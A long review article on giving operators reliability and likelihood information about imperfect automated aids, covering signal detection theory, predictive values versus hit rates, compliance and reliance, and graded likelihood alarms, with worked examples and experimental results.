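# Showing Operators the Reliability and Uncertainty of Automation: Findings and Limits

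## Imperfect automation and the case for telling operators how reliable it is

Pilots, drone controllers, security screeners, drivers and doctors work with automation that detects things, diagnoses them or recommends what to do, and that is sometimes wrong. In most of these systems a person, the operator, makes the final decision and must accept, check or override each report from the automated aid. Likelihood information is any statement of how likely the aid is to be right, such as a reliability figure in a training course, an alarm with an amber level below the red one, or a percentage beside a recommendation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested such statements since at least the 1980s, hoping that operators who know how reliable an aid is will follow it at the right times.

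A cockpit display can alert a pilot when another aircraft is on course to pass within three miles. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied a display of this kind with student pilots. Such displays project current flight paths forward, and the projection becomes less certain the further ahead it runs. As a result, some alerts are for aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance, and some real conflicts produce no alert. Every look at the raw traffic also takes the pilot's attention away from flying.

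The pilot can go wrong by following the display when it is in error, either turning away from a harmless aircraft or flying on towards a dangerous one because no alert came. Ignoring a correct alert is also a mistake, as is searching the sky for traffic when the display is correctly silent. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", terms the field still uses. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe examples of both from outside the laboratory. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

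### Signal detection theory

Most research on likelihood information borrows its measures from signal detection theory, which began as a way to study the limits of the human senses but applies to any detector, human or mechanical, that has to sort uncertain evidence into "event" and "no event". Four outcomes are possible. An alert for a real event is a hit, and a real event without an alert is a miss. An alert without an event is a false alarm, and silence without an event is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of events that trigger an alert, and the correct rejection rate is the share of non-events that don't. Reliability most often means the share of all cases that are hits or correct rejections.

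Errors arise because the evidence for events and the evidence for non-events overlap. The evidence for a conflict can be placed on a single scale from weak to strong. Values for real conflicts form a bell curve around a high average, and values for harmless passes form a second one around a lower average. Where the curves overlap, a reading could come from either. The detector's discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. For a detector with an evenly balanced threshold, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives hit and correct rejection rates of 69% each at a d′ of 1 and 87% each at a d′ of 2.3.

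That threshold, above which the alert sounds, is called the criterion. A designer can move it freely, but doing so doesn't change the two curves. Wickens and Colcombe tested their traffic display at two criterion settings, each with 46 conflicts and 34 harmless passes. Their counts show that lowering the criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms.

| | Higher criterion | Lower criterion |
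|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 91% |
| Reliability | 75% | 75% |

The lower criterion removed six misses and added six false alarms. Reliability stayed at 75%, so a pilot who knew only that figure could not tell which kind of error to expect. The hit rate of 91% is misleading too, because it makes the detector look better. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a change in hit rate can come from a change in discriminability or from a shift of the criterion, and that the hit rate alone cannot separate them. Separating them also requires the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that trigger an alert). Both rates are converted into standard deviations of the bell curve, and the false alarm value is subtracted from the hit value to give d′. The two settings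 have a d′ of about 1.3 and 1.4, so their discriminability is nearly the same.

Where the criterion ought to sit depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among all cases, and on what each outcome is worth. Douer and Meyer state the rule for a person working without an aid. It uses the likelihood ratio β: how many times more probable a given reading is under an event than under a non-event. The best cut-off is the reading at which

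β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)) / (V(hit) − V(miss))]

where P is the base rate and V the value of an outcome. In their example, a factory inspector looks for defective items, which make up 40% of the total. A correct decision earns one point, a false alarm loses one and a miss loses two. The formula gives 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the inspector should reject an item as soon as the evidence fits a defect better than it fits a sound item. Now let defects fall to one in a hundred and keep the same payoffs. The result is 99 × 2/3 = 66, and the inspector should let almost everything through. To bring the cut-off back to 1, a miss would have to cost 197 points.

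Designers of safety systems usually assume that a miss is that serious, so they set the alarm threshold low. When the event is also rare, a large share of alarms are false. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of all alarms may be false. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, because designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, and operators then learn to ignore the alarm.

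### What counts as misuse

Misuse and disuse are less simple than they look in hindsight. Research on AI advice commonly scores them by outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of that research (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), explains that accepting incorrect advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. But an operator who follows an aid that is right 95 times in 100, and has no way to check it, makes a sound choice all 100 times, including the five when the aid is wrong.

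In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) propose that a rational operator follows the aid whenever doing so brings the greatest gain or the smallest loss. Disuse is failing to follow the aid in those cases, and misuse is following it when one's own judgement would have served better. Even so, they measured misuse as the probability that the operator errs when the aid is wrong, and disuse as the probability that the operator errs when the aid is right. These measures score outcomes and are easy to collect, which may be why they persist.

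The standard used to judge reliance on AI can change whether people appear to rely on it too little or too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that in many experiments people with AI advice do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers sort the same errors by outcome, most of the loss seems to come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. Guo and colleagues also object that scoring by outcome treats cases where the human and the AI were about equally likely to be right like cases where one was clearly more likely to be right. The rational standard is fairer for judging likelihood information, because operators have only a probability when they choose.

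### Compliance, reliance and trust

An operator can respond both to an alarm's sound and to its silence. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in warnings might have two corresponding dimensions, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) made the distinction part of a wider analysis. Compliance means acting on an alert or recommendation, and reliance means doing nothing because the aid is silent. For example, a pilot complies with a traffic alert by attending to the traffic when it sounds, and relies on it by carrying on with other flying tasks until then. Dependence is the general term for both.

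The distinction matters because false alarms and misses should affect operators differently. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is correct. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. But *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that an aid prone to false alarms weakened both, while an aid prone to misses appeared to weaken only reliance. Studies also define compliance differently. Some count operators who turn to the alarm and investigate, while others count only those who act without checking, and the two measures can give very different numbers for the same people.

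In AI research, "reliance" has another sense. Raees and Papangelis use it for accepting AI advice in general, and Guo and colleagues define it as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Neither usage requires the system to be silent. In Meyer's terms, most of this behaviour is compliance, so a finding of "over-reliance on AI" usually means that people followed the AI's recommendations too readily, not that they stopped monitoring while it was silent.

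Trust is distinct from dependence. Lee and See define it as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the automation will help achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale, whereas they observe dependence directly. Dependence is also affected by workload, the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, and the time and effort needed to engage the automation. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have nothing else to go by. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that an aid's errors affect dependence through trust only if the operator faces a clear choice and some risk in depending on the aid. The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that many studies nonetheless treat the behaviour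 as if it were the attitude. A display may raise trust ratings without changing operators' decisions, which researchers can detect only by measuring trust and dependence separately.

Calibration has two meanings in this literature. A stated probability is well calibrated when it matches the observed frequency, so an aid should be right in about 80% of the cases it labels 80%. Trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust (overtrust) invites misuse, and too little (distrust) invites disuse. Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes good automation from poor. Stated probabilities need a similar quality. An aid that is right 75% of the time and labels every case 75% is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help an operator decide which cases to check.

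### The argument for disclosure

Suppose that checking an aid's report takes one minute and always shows whether the report is right, and that acting on a wrong report loses twenty minutes. If p is the probability that the aid is right, following it unchecked loses 20 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so checking saves time whenever p is below 95%. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, following it unchecked loses an average of five minutes per case, while checking takes one. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, the average loss is twelve seconds, so an operator who still checks every report wastes 48 seconds per case. Operators who mistake the 75% aid for the 99% one will rely on it too much (misuse), and those who make the opposite mistake will rely on it too little (disuse). Telling operators the value of p should prevent both errors.

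Lee and See reached similar advice by considering operators' trust in automation. They recommended that designers aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, show the automation's past performance and how it varies with the situation, and train operators in its expected reliability. In the theory of Guo and colleagues, one source of loss is a wrong belief about how often the aid is right, which accuracy figures may correct. Another is a poor choice by someone whose belief is correct, perhaps because they have no motive to think the case through. For that, Guo and colleagues suggest better incentives, clearer displays or designs that force people to reflect.

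*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviewed the experiments on disclosure and found mixed results. In some, likelihood information improved trust, dependence and performance, but in others operators depended on the aid no more appropriately than before. The minute-and-twenty arithmetic rests on many assumptions, and disclosure can fail if any of them is wrong.

To be useful, a reliability figure has to be accurate for the operator's situation. Reliability measured in one setting may not hold in another with different traffic, weather or base rates. The operator also has to understand the figure. A 95% hit rate is easy to mistake for a 95% chance that an alert is real, but that chance (the positive predictive value) also depends on the base rate and has to be calculated with Bayes' rule. Finally, the operator has to believe the figure, even when they have a strong impression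 that their own judgment is better. Dzindolet and colleagues describe participants who learned that an aid had made far fewer errors than they had, most of whom still preferred their own decisions.

Finally, the operator has to be able to use the figure. A low probability helps a pilot who can check the raw traffic, but does little for one who has no time to look or no other source of information. The operator's own judgement also has to be good where the aid's is poor, because an accurate warning that the aid is probably wrong helps little if the operator is likely to make the same mistake. The National Academies committee cites work in which calibrated trust made no difference when the person and the automation performed well and badly on the same cases.

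## Which probability the operator is told

Researchers who tell operators how reliable an aid is have not all given them the same figure. Du and colleagues sort the figures into three kinds, all of which come from the same four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Overall reliability uses all four:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases

Predictive values give the chance that a report from the aid is true, with one value for alerts and another for silence:

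positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

negative predictive value = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

Hit and correct rejection rates run in the opposite direction, from the true state of the world to the aid's response:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

correct rejection rate = correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms)

Du and colleagues used two automated threat detectors in their own experiment. The less reliable one produced these counts over 50 cases:

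| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 hits | 11 false alarms | 24 |
| Silence | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections | 26 |
| Total | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The rows give the predictive values: 13 of the 24 alerts were correct (54%), as were 24 of the 26 silences (92%). The columns give a hit rate of 13 out of 15 (87%) and a correct rejection rate of 24 out of 35 (69%). Overall, the detector was right in 37 of 50 cases (74%).

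An operator who has just heard an alert needs the 54%, the probability that the alert is correct. The 87% applies only to cases that contain a threat, and the operator doesn't know whether this case contains one. The 74% is an average of the two predictive values, weighted by the numbers of alerts and silences. An operator who applies it to every report will trust alerts too much and silence too little.

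### From hit rate to predictive value

The gap between these figures grows when the event is rare. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport security officer whose scanner sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. One bag in a hundred holds a threat. Bayes' rule converts the 95% chance of an alarm given a threat into the chance of a threat given an alarm, which is much lower:

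P(threat | alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) / [P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) + P(alarm | no threat) × P(no threat)]

= (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%

The reason is easier to see with counts of bags. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 hold a threat, and the scanner sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495 false alarms. The officer therefore hears 590 alarms, of which 95 are real.

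Overall reliability doesn't reveal the problem either. The scanner classifies 95% of all bags correctly, but a broken scanner that never sounded would classify 99% correctly. With the same hit and correct rejection rates, the share of true alarms would be 68% if one bag in ten held a threat and 89% if three in ten did. It would reach 95% only if half of all bags held one. Events are usually far more common in laboratory experiments than in real work, so participants who mistake the hit rate for the predictive value make a smaller error than a real security officer would.

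Du and colleagues list three reasons why people find the conversion hard. They may not know the base rate and have to estimate it. They may know it but ignore it, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Or they may confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm, since both sound like the probability of a correct detection.

Stating the numbers as counts helps with all three. "Of 590 alarms, 95 were real" uses natural frequencies, which are counts from a sample that contains events and non-events in their usual proportions. These counts already include the base rate, so the officer only has to divide 95 by 590. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians worked out the predictive value correctly in 10% of cases when the information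 came as probabilities and in 46%, still less than half, when it came as natural frequencies. Whole numbers lose most of this benefit when they leave out the base rate, as in "The scanner sounds for 95 of every 100 threats and 5 of every 100 harmless bags."

Hit and correct rejection rates remain common because they are the figures a manufacturer can supply. They describe the detector and hold wherever events are equally easy to detect, whereas a predictive value holds only at the base rate used to calculate it. Du and colleagues mention HIV tests, which doctors may know as "99% accurate" for infected and healthy patients alike. If one patient in a thousand is infected, only about 9% of positive results are correct. Finding the predictive value requires combining the manufacturer's rates with the local base rate, which a display can do more dependably than an operator in the middle of a task.

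### When an alarm is worth answering

An alarm that is true 16% of the time may still be worth answering, because the officer doesn't know which 16 of every 100 flagged bags hold threats. Du and colleagues write that, leaving aside the consequences of errors, the officer needs to check only 16 of the 100 bags and can spend the rest of the time on other work. Searching 16 bags chosen at random would find two or three of the 16 threats.

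The right decision depends on the costs. Let C_FA be the cost of answering a false alarm and C_miss the cost of ignoring a true one. If PPV is the positive predictive value, answering an alarm costs (1 − PPV) × C_FA on average, and ignoring it costs PPV × C_miss. Answering is therefore the better choice when

PPV > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless search, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 16%, the officer should therefore search after every alarm. If each needless search counts as one unit of loss, searching every bag loses 84 units per 100 alarms, searching none loses 144, and searching 16 at random loses about 134 on average. Searching any random share of the bags gives an average loss between those of searching all and searching none, so it can't do better than the better of those two.

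For this scanner, searching the bags that set off an alarm is worthwhile if a missed threat is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a needless search. Of the 9,410 bags that pass without an alarm, five hold a threat. If a missed threat were more than about 1,900 times as bad as a needless search, the officer should search these bags too, and the scanner would make no difference to what the officer does.

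Many operators have a third option, which is to look at other evidence before they decide. Schuler sets out a rule for this case, based on a proposal by Yang. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth and costs k. It is then the best choice when

k / C_miss < PPV < 1 − k / C_FA

If the two errors cause equal losses and a check causes a quarter as much loss, the operator should check every alarm with a predictive value between 25% and 75%. The operator should ignore every alarm below that range and act without checking on every alarm above it. The range shrinks as the loss from checking grows, and once that loss reaches half the loss from either error, checking is not the best choice at any predictive value.

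Operators need a predictive value to apply any of these rules. Hit and correct rejection rates must first be combined with the base rate, and overall reliability must be separated into one figure for alerts and another for silences.

### Three groups, three kinds of figure

Du and colleagues compared the three kinds of figure in a study of 60 university students. In a simulated drone mission, each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while also watching for a person in four images from the drones. Participants could see only the tracking task or the images at any one time, and each switch took half a second. A detector gave a spoken alert, "Danger", when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. In each ten-second trial, participants could earn up to ten points for tracking and five for detection, with correct reports earning less the longer they took.

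Each participant completed 50 trials with the detector in the table above and 50 with a better one, which had 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. One group of 20 learned the overall reliability (74% for the weaker detector and 90% for the better one). A second group learned the predictive values for alerts and silence (54% and 92% for the weaker detector, 78% and 97% for the better one). The remaining 20 learned the hit and correct rejection rates (87% and 69% for the weaker detector, 93% and 89% for the better one). Before starting, participants practised calculating their group's type of figure from an example until they got it right, and the figure stayed on the screen throughout. After every trial, they also learned whether their detection had been correct.

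Du and colleagues counted compliance only when a participant reported a threat after an alert without looking at the images. They counted reliance when the detector was silent and the participant neither reported a threat nor looked at the images. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every five trials.

| Detector and figure | Trust | Compliance | Reliance | Detection accuracy | Tracking score | Total score |
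|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, overall reliability | 53 | 32% | 47% | 84% | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Weaker, predictive values | 53 | 18% | 84% | 86% | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Weaker, hit and correct rejection rates | 59 | 33% | 38% | 85% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Better, overall reliability | 77 | 58% | 80% | 90% | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Better, predictive values | 72 | 48% | 91% | 91% | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Better, hit and correct rejection rates | 70 | 55% | 60% | 90% | 7.1 | 11.4 |

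The better detector raised every measure in the table. The kind of figure participants were told significantly affected reliance, tracking and total score, but not trust, compliance or detection accuracy. Its largest effect was on reliance with the weaker detector. Participants who knew that silence was correct 92% of the time left most silences unchecked, while the other two groups checked more than half of them.

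Fewer checks left more time for tracking. Schuler reanalysed the data and reports how often each group looked at the images after alerts and after silences. With the weaker detector, these rates come to about 22 looks in 50 trials for the group with predictive values, 29 for the group with overall reliability and 31 for the group with hit and correct rejection rates. The group with predictive values checked slightly more alerts than the other groups but far fewer silences. Only two of the 26 silences were wrong, so skipping those checks barely reduced the group's detection.

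The results give stronger grounds for avoiding hit and correct rejection rates than for preferring predictive values to overall reliability. Participants shown predictive values or overall reliability had higher total scores than those shown hit and correct rejection rates. But the first two groups scored nearly the same, even though their reliance on the weaker detector was very different. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

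The group given hit and correct rejection rates was also at a disadvantage because Du and colleagues didn't tell any group that threats appeared in 30% of trials. A hit rate of 87% and a correct rejection rate of 69% imply that 55% of alerts are true if the base rate is 30%, but only 13% if it is 5%. Participants could have estimated the base rate from the feedback after each trial, but this would have been hard while tracking and detecting. The experiment therefore can't show whether they failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly or lacked one of the numbers it requires. Du and colleagues propose a further study that provides the base rate.

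The paper offers two explanations for the lack of any effect on trust. A single rating scale may be too crude to detect a difference, or participants may have based their trust on the detector's actual performance, which was the same in all three groups. Either way, a study that measured only trust ratings would have missed the effect on reliance.

### How much reliance is optimal

Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the standard for optimal behaviour. When silence is correct 92% of the time, they argue, the operator should rely on 92 silences in 100 and check the other eight. By this measure, the group with predictive values was close to optimal, with reliance of 84% and 91% against targets of 92% and 97%.

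The benchmark contains the same mistake as the airport calculation. Silent trials all looked alike until the participant switched to the images. Someone who checked a random eight of every 100 silent trials would find, on average, fewer than one of the eight missed threats. If checking is worthwhile in one silent trial, it is worthwhile in all of them, so the best policy is to rely on every silence or on none. Choosing an option as often as it is likely to be correct is called probability matching. Someone who accepts a random 70% of alarms that are 70% reliable and rejects the rest will be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who accepts them all.

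Given how the task was scored, participants should have relied on every silence. In a later experiment with the same task, Schuler found that tracking scores were 3.97 points lower on average in trials where participants looked at the images. After a silence from the weaker detector, a look had an 8% chance of revealing a threat worth at most five points, an average gain of no more than 0.4 points. With the better detector, looking after a silence was even less worthwhile.

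With the weaker detector, 46% of alerts were false, so looking after an alert could save up to 2.3 points on average. That is less than the 3.97 points lost by looking, so participants should have reported every alert without looking. The 3.97 figure is not exact, because it compares trials in which people chose to look with trials in which they didn't, and people who look often may also be poorer at tracking. The conclusion about alerts would change if the true loss were a little over half that figure, while the conclusion about silence would change only if it were a tenth.

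A pilot study by Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To balance the two tasks, they set the detection score to make up for the 3.7 tracking points that pilot participants lost when they did both tasks at once. But a participant who never looked at the images could have kept most of the detection points by following the detector. With the weaker detector, this would have earned about 3.7 detection points per trial. Pilot participants who only tracked averaged 8.8 points, so someone who tracked equally well and always followed the detector could have earned about 12.5 in total, more than the 9.9 to 11.0 that the three groups averaged. With the better detector, the same strategy could have earned about 13.3, compared with group averages of 11.4 to 12.2.

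By this standard, all three groups checked too much, including the one that looked nearly optimal. Du and colleagues also noticed excessive checking, particularly after alerts, and report that participants found the tracking boring and preferred to look at the images. The groups still rank the same for reliance, since the group with predictive values remained the closest to 100%.

Schuler's reanalysis shows that individual participants didn't match their reliance to the predictive value, even when the average was close to it. In the second half of the trials with the weaker detector, 14 of the 20 participants given predictive values relied on at least 90% of silences, compared with two of those given overall reliability and five of those given hit and correct rejection rates. In this last group, 11 participants checked at least 90% of silences, up from six in the first half. Most people had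 settled on either relying on nearly all silences or checking nearly all of them, and the kind of figure they were given strongly affected which they chose.

Selective checking does make sense when cases differ in ways the operator can see. An officer who knows that a certain type of bag is harder to scan should check more of those bags when the system gives no alarm. Each type of bag then has its own predictive value, and the all-or-nothing rule applies to each type separately.

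### Earlier experiments by kind of figure

Du and colleagues devised their classification partly to explain why earlier experiments on disclosure had produced conflicting results. Disclosure succeeded most clearly in experiments that gave participants predictive values. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) asked participants to tell friends from enemies using a combat identification system. The system was always right when it identified a soldier as a friend, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or a neutral. Participants worked without the aid and with versions that were 67% and 80% reliable, and half of them were told the positive predictive value.

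Luo, Du and Yang report in *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust* that informed participants relied on the system more appropriately, as shown by a response bias β closer to the optimum. β measures how much evidence a participant needed before treating a soldier as an enemy. The positive predictive value suited this task well because only the "unknown" answers were in doubt. Overall reliability would have combined these with the "friend" answers, which were never wrong.

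A follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) kept the predictive values and varied how participants saw them. The display was a pie chart or a random mesh, with the likelihood information either integrated or separate. Participants relied on the system more appropriately, and were better at telling friends from enemies, with the integrated displays and with the mesh. Predictive values don't always help. Du and colleagues also count among these studies a sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017) in which a likelihood display didn't improve detection.

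Overall reliability also has some support. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, started from the finding that people tend to trust a complex system as a whole rather than judge each component separately. Their participants supervised four drones that automatically labelled targets as enemy or friendly. According to Du and colleagues, participants who knew the rate of correct identifications used a more appropriate strategy and performed better. Similarly, in Du and colleagues' own drone experiment, participants scored better when told the overall reliability than when told the hit and correct rejection rates. Overall reliability may be enough when operators mainly need to decide how much attention an aid needs, not whether to believe a particular alert.

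There is less evidence against hit rates. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had participants track a target, manage fuel and monitor gauges at the same time. Automation reset gauges that went out of range, but it sometimes missed one, and the participant then had to step in. Participants were told that the automation's reliability was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". These figures were essentially hit rates, and knowing them appeared to improve neither trust nor performance.

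The choice of figure is a plausible explanation for that result. An operator who sees no reset needs to know how likely all the gauges are to be fine, which depends on how often they fail. Suppose a gauge is faulty 2% of the time and the automation catches half of these faults. When no reset occurs, the gauge is fine 99% of the time. An operator told only the 50% hit rate, which sounds alarming, would have little idea how often to check the gauges.

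A simpler reason for caution is that Bagheri and Jamieson had no uninformed group of their own. As Luo and colleagues note, Bagheri and Jamieson compared their results with those of an earlier study in which participants didn't know the hit rate. Differences in participants or procedure between the two experiments could have hidden a benefit. The earlier studies also differ from one another in their tasks and aids as well as in the kind of figure they gave operators, so sorting them by figure can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. The direct comparison by Du and colleagues is much better evidence.

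Du and colleagues had no group without a figure, so their experiment can't show whether any of the three kinds is better than giving no figure. Schuler later used the same drone task with 78 participants in three groups of 26. One group received predictive values, one received them as frequencies, and one received no information. Each participant completed 100 trials with a detector that had 40 hits, 10 misses, 20 false alarms and 30 correct rejections, so alerts were correct 67% of the time and silences 75%.

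Total scores, average compliance and average reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the frequency format did affect individual policies. In the last quarter of the experiment, ten participants given frequencies relied on at least 90% of silences, compared with five given percentages and four given no information. Schuler took the no-information group's data from an earlier experiment in the dissertation, so the comparison with that group has the same kind of weakness as Bagheri and Jamieson's.

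The choice of detector may also explain why disclosure had so little effect. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the weaker detector's predictive values were 54% for alerts and 92% for silences, so participants who knew them had a clear reason to check the alerts and not the silences. Here the values were 67% and 75%, so knowing them gave participants little reason to check one more than the other. The frequency format also had little to add, because it spares people the work of Bayes' rule and a predictive value already includes that calculation.

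## Alarms graded by likelihood

An ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent. When events are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the airport scanner. Every alarm also looks the same to the operator, whether the evidence barely passed the threshold or went far beyond it. A likelihood alarm has several alert levels, such as amber and red, and a higher-level alert is more likely to be real.

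### The cry-wolf effect

Operators who hear many false alarms tend to answer later ones slowly or not at all, a pattern called the cry-wolf effect. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave participants a tracking task while a detector issued warnings. Bonuses and penalties depended on both tracking accuracy and the speed of responses to warnings. Participants responded quickly when the warnings' predictive value was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling values, some responses were fast and others slow, with few in between. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies close to optimal for the payoffs, so responding slowly to an alarm that is often false can be a sensible way to protect the other task.

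Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often 138 students responded to alarms while working on a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and the rest used an all-or-none strategy. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on response rates.

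Later work found less probability matching. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. A red light marked containers that an automatic inspection had judged faulty. The students decided whether to rework these containers while also calculating and sending orders for chemicals. They learned the alarm's characteristics from practice and from a table of its correct and incorrect outputs. The students were split into five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of alarms were true.

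Most students either answered or ignored nearly all alarms, although the average response rates looked like probability matching, rising with the predictive value from 16% in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the two highest. In the two highest groups, 16 of 21 students answered at least 90% of alarms. In the other three groups, 16 of 35 students ignored at least 90%, three answered nearly all, and the remaining 16 mixed the two responses. Students lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so ignoring alarms that were usually false was best for their score, though it would be dangerous in a real plant.

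The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in a second experiment, in which 80 students could check a container before deciding. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more. But each check took about eight seconds, and students in the three groups with the lowest predictive values sent about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Students checked about as often when a check took 14 seconds, although Manzey and colleagues found that the workload from other tasks affected the result. A two-state alarm that is usually false therefore leads operators to miss events when they can't check it, and takes up their time when they can.

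### Adding a second threshold

Suppose a detector has a d′ of 2 and events make up 10% of cases. If we measure the strength of the evidence in standard deviations above the average for non-events, the average for events is 2. A single alarm with its threshold at 1 sounds for 84% of events and 16% of non-events, so 37% of its alarms are true.

A second threshold at 2 splits these alarms into a red "warning" above it and an amber "caution" below it. Half of all events lie above 2, but only 2.3% of non-events do. In 10,000 cases, the counts are:

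| Output | Events | Non-events | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red warning | 500 | 205 | 71% |
| Amber caution | 341 | 1,223 | 22% |
| Silence | 159 | 7,572 | 2% |
| Single alarm (red and amber together) | 841 | 1,428 | 37% |

With graded alarms, the operator can treat 705 of the 2,269 alarms differently from the other 1,564. The same cases still set off the detector, which is no better than before at separating events from non-events.

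How much this helps depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a needless response. If a miss is twice as bad, answering is worthwhile when the predictive value is above 33%, so an operator with the single alarm should answer every time. If each needless response counts as one unit of loss, the total loss is 1,746 units, including the events that set off no alarm. With two levels, the operator should answer the red alerts and ignore the amber ones, which reduces the loss to 1,205. But if a miss is ten times as bad, even an amber alert is worth answering, and the levels make no difference. In this example, the levels change the decision only when a miss is between about 0.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a needless response.

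An operator who answers every red alert and no amber ones gets the same result as someone with a single alarm set at the higher threshold. If operators have no other evidence, a designer who knows the consequences of misses and false alarms could therefore leave out the amber level. The amber level is useful when operators can check an alert, know something the detector doesn't, or work where those consequences change from hour to hour.

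The advantage of two levels is clearest when the operator can check alerts before responding. Suppose that a needless response carries a loss of 1 unit, a check half a unit and a miss 4 units. By the rule in the previous section, the operator should check any alert with a predictive value between 12.5% and 50%. With the single alarm, the operator must check all 2,269 alerts. With two levels, the operator can act at once on the 705 red alerts and check only the amber ones. The loss from handling alerts falls by about 13%, from 1,135 units to 987, because the time saved by not checking red alerts outweighs the 205 needless responses to them.

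Likelihood alarms could therefore improve decisions about the alerted event and leave more attention for other tasks. An experiment has to measure performance on both the alarm task and the other tasks to tell these benefits apart.

### Decisions about the alerted event

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed and tested the design in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). They expected busy operators to leave low-level alerts until they had time and to turn to high-level ones at once. Colcombe describes their experiment in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* (2006). Participants did an easy or hard tracking task while also doing a diagnostic task with help from an alarm. The alarm had two or four states and used colours or speech. The four states were silence or white, "possible signal" in green, "likely signal" in yellow and "urgent signal" in magenta.

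The four-state alarm improved performance on the diagnostic task when tracking was hard, but it had no effect on tracking. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that only four people took part, so the experiment is better evidence that the idea was worth pursuing than that it works.

Bustamante and Bliss (*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, 2005) tested 30 students at a much more realistic base rate, with an engine fault in 1% of the seconds sampled. While tracking a target and managing fuel, participants received 100 alarms in 30 minutes, of which 18 were true. In one session, all the alarms looked and sounded alike. In the other, 16 were red "danger" alarms (14 true) and 84 were yellow "warning" alarms (four true). The researchers told participants these likelihoods beforehand.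 To respond to an alarm, participants opened a screen with the engine readings, then decided whether to correct a fault.

| | Two-state alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms answered | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms answered | 54% | 27% |
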